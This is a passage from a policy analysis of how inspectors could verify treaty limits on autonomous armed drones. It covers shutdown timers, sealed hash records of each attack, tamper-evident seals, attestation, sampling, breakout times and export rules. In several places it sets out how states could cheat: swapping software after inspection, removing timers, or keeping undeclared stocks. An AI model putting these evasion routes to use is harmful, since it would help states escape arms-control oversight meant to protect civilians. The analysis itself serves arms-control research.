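| Range | A test flight, or an estimate from weight, engine and fuel | Fuel, battery or load |
| Separate shutdown device | Its presence and wiring, and whether samples stop when permission lapses | The device, one weapon at a time |
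| Authorisation period set in software | How samples behave that day | The setting, perhaps on every weapon at once |
| Engagement count set in software | How samples behave that day | The setting, perhaps on every weapon at once |
| Attacks per approval across a group | The control station's records | The station's software |

To check the software limits, inspectors could withhold approval from a few drones and watch whether they stop. Reading the code might not add much certainty. Even well-documented software can be very hard to interpret, and a state could deliberately obscure it (Gubrud 2014, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*). Türkiye's position on source code suggests that many states would refuse access anyway. If inspectors did read the code and found nothing wrong, the owner could still quickly upload a different version (Altmann 2024, *Verification Is Possible*).

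Treaty drafters can make a limit easier to check by requiring it to be in a separate device. Inspectors can find, remove and test a thirty-minute timer that has its own hardware and wiring, but they mostly have to rely on the owner's assurance if the timer is a line in the flight software.

### Counting missiles and telling aircraft apart

The most thorough Cold War inspections dealt with objects that could be counted. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Inspectors counted the missiles, examined serial numbers and watched the destruction, according to *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), a paper on governing AI models with military uses. The ban made their job simpler because any missile found later would have been a violation, whatever software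 it ran.

Even so, inspectors had to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the two carried different arrangements of warheads, so experts developed equipment to distinguish them by the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no comparable physical measurement exists for AI. That is a serious problem for any rule about how a weapon chooses targets, but less so for a rule requiring a separate shutdown device, which inspectors can physically examine.

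Another solution is to make permitted and forbidden types look different. Under the SALT II agreement of 1979, bombers that carried long-range cruise missiles counted towards a stricter limit. The United States added a rounded fairing where the wings of its missile-carrying B-52Gs met the fuselage, so that Soviet satellites could pick them out. Although SALT II never entered into force, both countries broadly kept to its limits until 1986. A treaty on drones could similarly require the shutdown device to be in a standard housing on the outside of the weapon. But an empty housing would look the same, so inspectors would still have to test samples.

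Altmann would prefer a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and attachment points for weapons. He accepts that it is too late, since about 40 countries have armed drones. He suggests instead that states exchange photographs and dimensions of their uncrewed weapons, much as European states did for tanks, and allow foreign observers at bases and exercises.

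### What happened to New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a chosen missile and check that a converted bomber could no longer carry nuclear weapons. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes a small number of highly structured inspections like these as a useful precedent for inspecting data centres. Such inspections could also be a model for drone depots.

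The two countries paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended inspections and data exchanges in February 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Russia promised to keep to the main limits. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that the United States considered the suspension unlawful and responded with countermeasures. By 2024, American inspectors had not counted Russian warheads for four years. A US assessment quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* held that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of that year.

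New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe its limits for another year without verification, and President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently did not respond formally before the deadline. Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that an American official later said the United States had proposed multilateral talks instead. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said negotiations on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). The American, Russian and Chinese leaders have since agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but this is a statement of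 intent, and no treaty has replaced New START.

Inspections depend on both sides continuing to allow them. If a state stopped, what inspectors had learned about its autonomous weapons would go out of date sooner than what they had learned about its missiles. A missile count stays roughly right for months because missiles take time to build, whereas a state could change a software setting the same day inspectors checked it.

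Strong verification has also become rare. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. States also may not use the inspection rights they have. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows "challenge inspections" of suspected violations, but no state has ever had one carried out, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

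### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann proposed a way round the software problem in 2013. They considered it virtually impossible to prove in advance that a drone has no hidden autonomous mode, so they would have investigators check afterwards whether a person had controlled a particular attack. The scheme has six steps:

1. During an attack, the control station records the video and data that the operator sees, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and commander. The state keeps this record.
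2. A computer reduces the part of the record around the attack to a *hash*, a short code that works like a fingerprint. If anyone later changes a single bit of the record, the hash no longer matches, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. A "glass box" at the station stores the hash with the time of the command. The name refers to the box's hardware and software, which would be open for anyone to examine.
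4. The station sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the drone. That box separately logs when the weapon fires, with a hash of the drone's own data.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check that the boxes work, and copy the hashes and times.
6. If someone questions an attack, the state hands over the original record. The organisation computes the hash again, and a match shows that the state has not altered the record since the box stored the hash.

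The command could have caused the attack only if the time recorded in the station's box is earlier than the time the weapon fired. The station's hash in the drone's box also shows that the station and the drone were in contact.

Altmann's 2024 version would let the state wait until the record no longer helps an enemy, perhaps for months but probably not much more than a year. The organisation could pick attacks to check at random or follow up suspicions. Warning signs would include a reaction too fast for a person, or a swarm splitting into so many independent groups that controlling them would have taken an unrealistic number of operators.

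Gubrud and Altmann designed the scheme for a treaty that bans autonomous weapons and requires a person to select each target. With some changes, it could also check re-authorisation. The station would seal a record of each approval, including the picture of the road that the officer saw, and the drone's box would log each attack. Suppose approvals last 30 minutes and allow two attacks each. The sealed records show approvals at 12:00 and 12:30, and the drone logs attacks at 12:41 and 13:07. The second attack came seven minutes after the last approval expired, so the shutdown had failed or somebody had disabled it. Three attacks between 12:30 and 13:00 would show that the drone had exceeded its engagement limit.

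### What the records would miss

A matching hash proves that a record is unaltered, but not that a person made a real decision. If the software picked the target and an officer pressed the button without looking, the video might look like a normal approval. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a command was a particular person's action. The recorded times would at least expose the worst cases, such as an officer who approved a drone every 18 seconds all afternoon.

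The scheme also can't detect a mode that nobody has used. A drone could pass every check for ten years with an unlimited mode installed and then switch to it in a war. The records are therefore more useful for enforcing rules on how a weapon is used than rules on how it is designed.

Unregistered weapons would leave no sealed record. Investigators would need wreckage, witnesses or intelligence to connect an attack to a state, and the state could deny that the weapon was its own. A state could also claim that an enemy strike had destroyed the original record. A treaty might treat a missing record as evidence of a violation, but control stations near the front do get destroyed, so a state that had complied could also be missing records.

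Weapons that explode with their target destroy any records they carry. Altmann suggests that a munition should send its data to the station just before it strikes, and that the station should seal this data along with its own record. This works if the munition is in contact with its operator, but an autonomous munition may be in a jammed area where it can't send anything. The station would then have a record of the launch approval but not of what the munition hit. Altmann acknowledges that these weapons still need their own rules.

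States would also worry about secrecy. Each hash in the organisation's database comes with a time, so someone who stole the database could learn when and how often each station attacked. Gubrud and Altmann write that a thief would find only "strings of gibberish", but this is true only of the hashes themselves. Inspectors could reduce the danger by copying the hashes less often, but a state that managed to open a glass box would then have longer to replace a record and its hash together before anyone had a copy.

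Gubrud argues that the prospect of being caught should be enough to deter states. That seems optimistic in a major war, where a commander would weigh an inquiry a year away against losing a battle today. It is more plausible for a peacetime patrol or a small intervention, when a government cares more about its reputation. The scheme would probably be cheap, since armies already routinely record remote-controlled attacks. But in 2024 Altmann wrote that it still needed development, testing and a systematic study of how states might cheat.

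### Seals and proof of software

An inspector who has tested a shutdown device needs to know on the next visit whether anyone has opened it. Ansari, writing about AI chips, argues that a treaty should aim for hardware that is tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof. A state with good laboratories can probably break into its own devices, but perhaps not without leaving traces. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a design that derives a secret key from physical measurements of the enclosure. Opening the enclosure changes the measurements, so the device can no longer recover its key.

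*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory test of tamper detection that monitored how radio waves travelled between two antennas inside a desktop computer. A robot inserted a needle 0.3 mm thick at 250 positions. The system detected every insertion when it used a very wide band of frequencies. With a narrow band, which would be easier to license, it missed 77% of insertions in one test. An electronically controlled reflector inside the case reduced the misses to between 36% and 70% at the same frequency, depending on the reflector's settings.

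These figures come from a test in which the researchers set the alarm threshold just high enough to avoid false alarms. A drone vibrates, heats up and may spend years in a depot, so false alarms would be harder to avoid. If each false alarm erased the drone's keys, a more sensitive seal would cause more unintended shutdowns.

*Remote attestation* lets a device prove which software it is running. As the device starts, a security chip records a hash of each program, and it can later report the result in a form that other software on the device can't forge. In *ESAU* (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, took about half a second to produce this proof. *ESAU* also reports a simulation in which 100,000 devices took between 1.7 and 3.2 seconds to pass their results along a branching network.

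Hsu and colleagues assume that the chip is completely trustworthy and that the owner wants to know whether someone else has altered the device. Under a treaty, the owner is the suspect and has the device in its own workshop. Ansari thinks the most serious threat from a state is a hidden weakness added during design or manufacture, because it would affect every chip in a production run. Ansari also thinks attestation strong enough to withstand a state still needs research and development.

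A matching hash also shows only that the device is running the expected program. Someone must have checked that the program obeys the rule. This is reasonable for a small timer whose code every party has read, and checking only the timer would let states keep their targeting software secret. Inspectors would still need to open some weapons to confirm that the timer controls the firing circuit.

Nuclear inspectors have a related technique, which compares a warhead with a "golden copy" that they have already authenticated. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) aims to make this comparison without revealing the warhead's design and with less digital equipment that each side would have to trust. Inspectors could compare shutdown devices with a sealed reference device in the same way. They would also have to protect their own instruments from tampering by the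 host country. In *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, Li and Vavrek (2026) compared the responses of two radiation detectors and detected an attempt to tamper with one of them. Both papers concern nuclear inspections, and neither tested a weapon's timer.

### Sampling an arsenal of millions

Inspectors can check a random sample of weapons instead of every one. The arithmetic is the same as for the shutdown tests described earlier. If 1% of the drones lack a working timer, checking 299 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, whether there are 100,000 drones or two million. At two hours per drone, ten inspectors could finish in about eight working days.

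Sampling is much less likely to expose a small special unit. If a state removed the timers from 1,000 drones out of a million, which could do a great deal of harm, inspectors would need about 3,000 samples for the same 95% chance of finding one. If the state kept those drones in an undeclared warehouse, inspectors would have no chance.

Mass production from civilian parts makes undeclared weapons more likely. When small workshops assemble drones from components that hobbyists also buy, inspectors may have no complete list of drones to sample. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) finds limited use of attestation and similar defences in low-cost drones, and warns that the keys could be difficult to manage at scale. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) lists several proposed attestation methods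 for swarms, including some for networks that change shape as the drones move. These methods help an owner who has a list of its drones, but an inspector would lack such a list.

Chip prices are not the main obstacle. Hsu and colleagues put a suitable security chip at 20 to 80 cents in bulk, so buying one for each of two million drones would cost at most $1.6 million, before installation.

Limits on size and weight are the easiest to check once drones are mass-produced, because anyone who finds a drone, even a wrecked one, can estimate its size and weight. Checking control stations is more practical than checking every drone. If each station approved 100 drones a year, an arsenal of two million would need 20,000 stations. That is a lot, but inspectors could check a sample of them.

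People may be a better source of evidence than equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that whistleblowers and interviews could check loosely defined commitments that technical methods can't. An order to remove timers from 100,000 drones would have to reach many technicians, and one of them might report it. Gubrud and Altmann propose national laws that would require soldiers and citizens to report violations. The risk of being reported would deter violations in a country with a free press, but only weakly in one that imprisons whistleblowers.

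### How quickly a state could remove a limit

Arms control specialists call it *breakout* when a state abandons a limit and rapidly builds or deploys what the treaty forbade. Suppose an army has 100,000 drones and 500 technicians who each work ten hours a day. The times in this table are illustrative.

| Limit | Work needed | Time to change the whole arsenal |
|---|---|---|
| Timer in software | One minute per drone | About 3 hours |
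| Separate timer device | 30 minutes per drone | 10 days |
| Maximum size of the weapon | New drones, at 10,000 a month | 10 months |

Gubrud and Altmann argue that a state could not easily hide a programme to build powerful autonomous weapons, because the weapons would need extensive development and testing. This is a good argument about a complete ban but a weaker one about timers, because a drone with a timer already has working targeting software, and removing the timer may need only a few tests.

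Fast breakout would give a cheat only a brief advantage, because both sides can do it. If one army lifted its software limits on Monday, its opponent could do the same by Tuesday. A small hidden stock of nuclear missiles, by contrast, could decide a war before the other side had time to respond. States could therefore accept weaker checks on a timer than on warheads. But both sides would probably drop a software limit in the first days of a major war, so the limit would matter mostly before then, during patrols and crises in which a mistaken attack might start the war.

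A separate device would last longer and give more warning. But it would increase the reward for cheating, since the honest side would need ten days to catch up. A treaty requiring hardware timers would therefore need better inspections than one accepting software timers.

### Exported and captured weapons

A built-in limit is more durable when the weapon's owner bought the weapon rather than made it. A country that buys drones may not have the source code or a factory, and altering the shutdown device might void the seller's support. The buyer can also test samples before paying, which would check the limit without treaty inspectors.

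The Arms Trade Treaty already gives exporters a reason to care whether these limits work. Human Rights Watch explains that parties to the treaty must assess whether weapons they export could be used to violate the laws of war, and must refuse the export if the risk remains "overriding" after any measures to reduce it. They must also take steps to prevent weapons from being diverted to other users. An exporting government could count a reliable shutdown device among these measures. It could also use the device as an excuse to approve a sale it should have refused, because the device would not stop a buyer who deliberately renews permission to attack civilians.

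An army that shoots down hundreds of enemy drones can take the wreckage apart and check whether the timers are there. No state can refuse this kind of inspection, and it continues in wartime, when treaty inspectors would probably have left. A state accused of omitting the timers can reply that its enemy removed them after the crash, but an intact tamper-evident seal from the factory would make that harder to believe.

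Armed groups also supply themselves with captured weapons. Ansari's analysis suggests that attackers with moderate resources might defeat the protections on individual devices but would struggle to do so on thousands of them. That difficulty would do little to prevent an attack on a market, which takes only a few working drones.

A system of inspections would not cover groups that build their own drones. Human Rights Watch argues that clear prohibitions create a stigma that can influence armed groups as well as states that have not joined a treaty. There is some precedent for this. Dozens of armed groups have signed pledges against anti-personnel mines with Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation. Stigma can influence a group that wants recognition as a future government, but probably not one that sets out to kill civilians. It is also easier to stigmatise a drone that hunts people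 by itself than one whose approval lasts 40 minutes instead of 30.

### When states check their own weapons

National legal reviews are a weaker alternative to international inspection. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that are party to it to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) notes that many states are already legally required to conduct these reviews, and objects to draft wording that could make them seem optional.

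Reviewers can read the source code, study failed tests and question the engineers, which no foreign inspector is likely to be allowed to do. But they work for the government that wants the weapon. Wan and colleagues compare a treaty under which states only report on themselves to pupils marking their own homework. Article 36 requires even less, since reviewers don't have to publish anything.

Reviewing these weapons well also takes significant technical and financial resources, according to Boulanin's *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, which recommends that states share information and methods. A small country buying a few hundred drones may have to rely on the manufacturer's test results. Software updates make the problem worse because each one could change what the reviewers approved, yet the final Geneva report reportedly dropped the provision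 on reviewing modified weapons.

A design mandate would make Article 36 reviews more useful. The reviews cover the broad question of whether a weapon is legal, on which lawyers in two countries may disagree. With a mandate, testers could also check whether the weapon stops within 30 minutes of its last approval, which has a definite answer. If states agreed to publish how they tested this and how many samples failed, other governments could at least compare the results.

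### Rules that nobody can fully check

Several bans work without verification. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the rules against expanding bullets, blinding lasers and weapons whose fragments don't show up on X-rays. But these rules are easy to keep, because the banned weapons offer armies little that others don't. The ban on biological weapons also lacks formal verification, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes it as notoriously violated.

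A renewal rule probably falls between these cases. States would be most tempted to cheat during long patrols and under heavy jamming, when following the rule would put them at the greatest disadvantage.

A rule can still influence what armies buy before anyone inspects a weapon. Suppose a company sells drones to 20 countries, and 15 of them require a separate shutdown device. The company may find it cheaper to put the device in every drone than to make two versions. Once the device is part of the standard design, removing it takes a deliberate decision. Somebody has to sign the order, and a technician might leak it.

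Cluster munitions provide some evidence of this influence. Wan and colleagues argue that the 2008 convention has damaged the reputations of countries that use them, although the United States, Russia and China never signed it. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making them, partly because it had become politically difficult to get approval for foreign sales. But existing stocks remained, and the United States sent some to Ukraine in 2023. Both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions openly.

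*Code and Conflict*, published by the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, argues that legal standards for autonomous weapons would be worth setting even if some states stayed out. The argument is most convincing for countries that import drones or make them for export, because their suppliers or customers may insist on the standard. It is least convincing for a country at war that builds millions of its own drones and has no foreign customers to lose.
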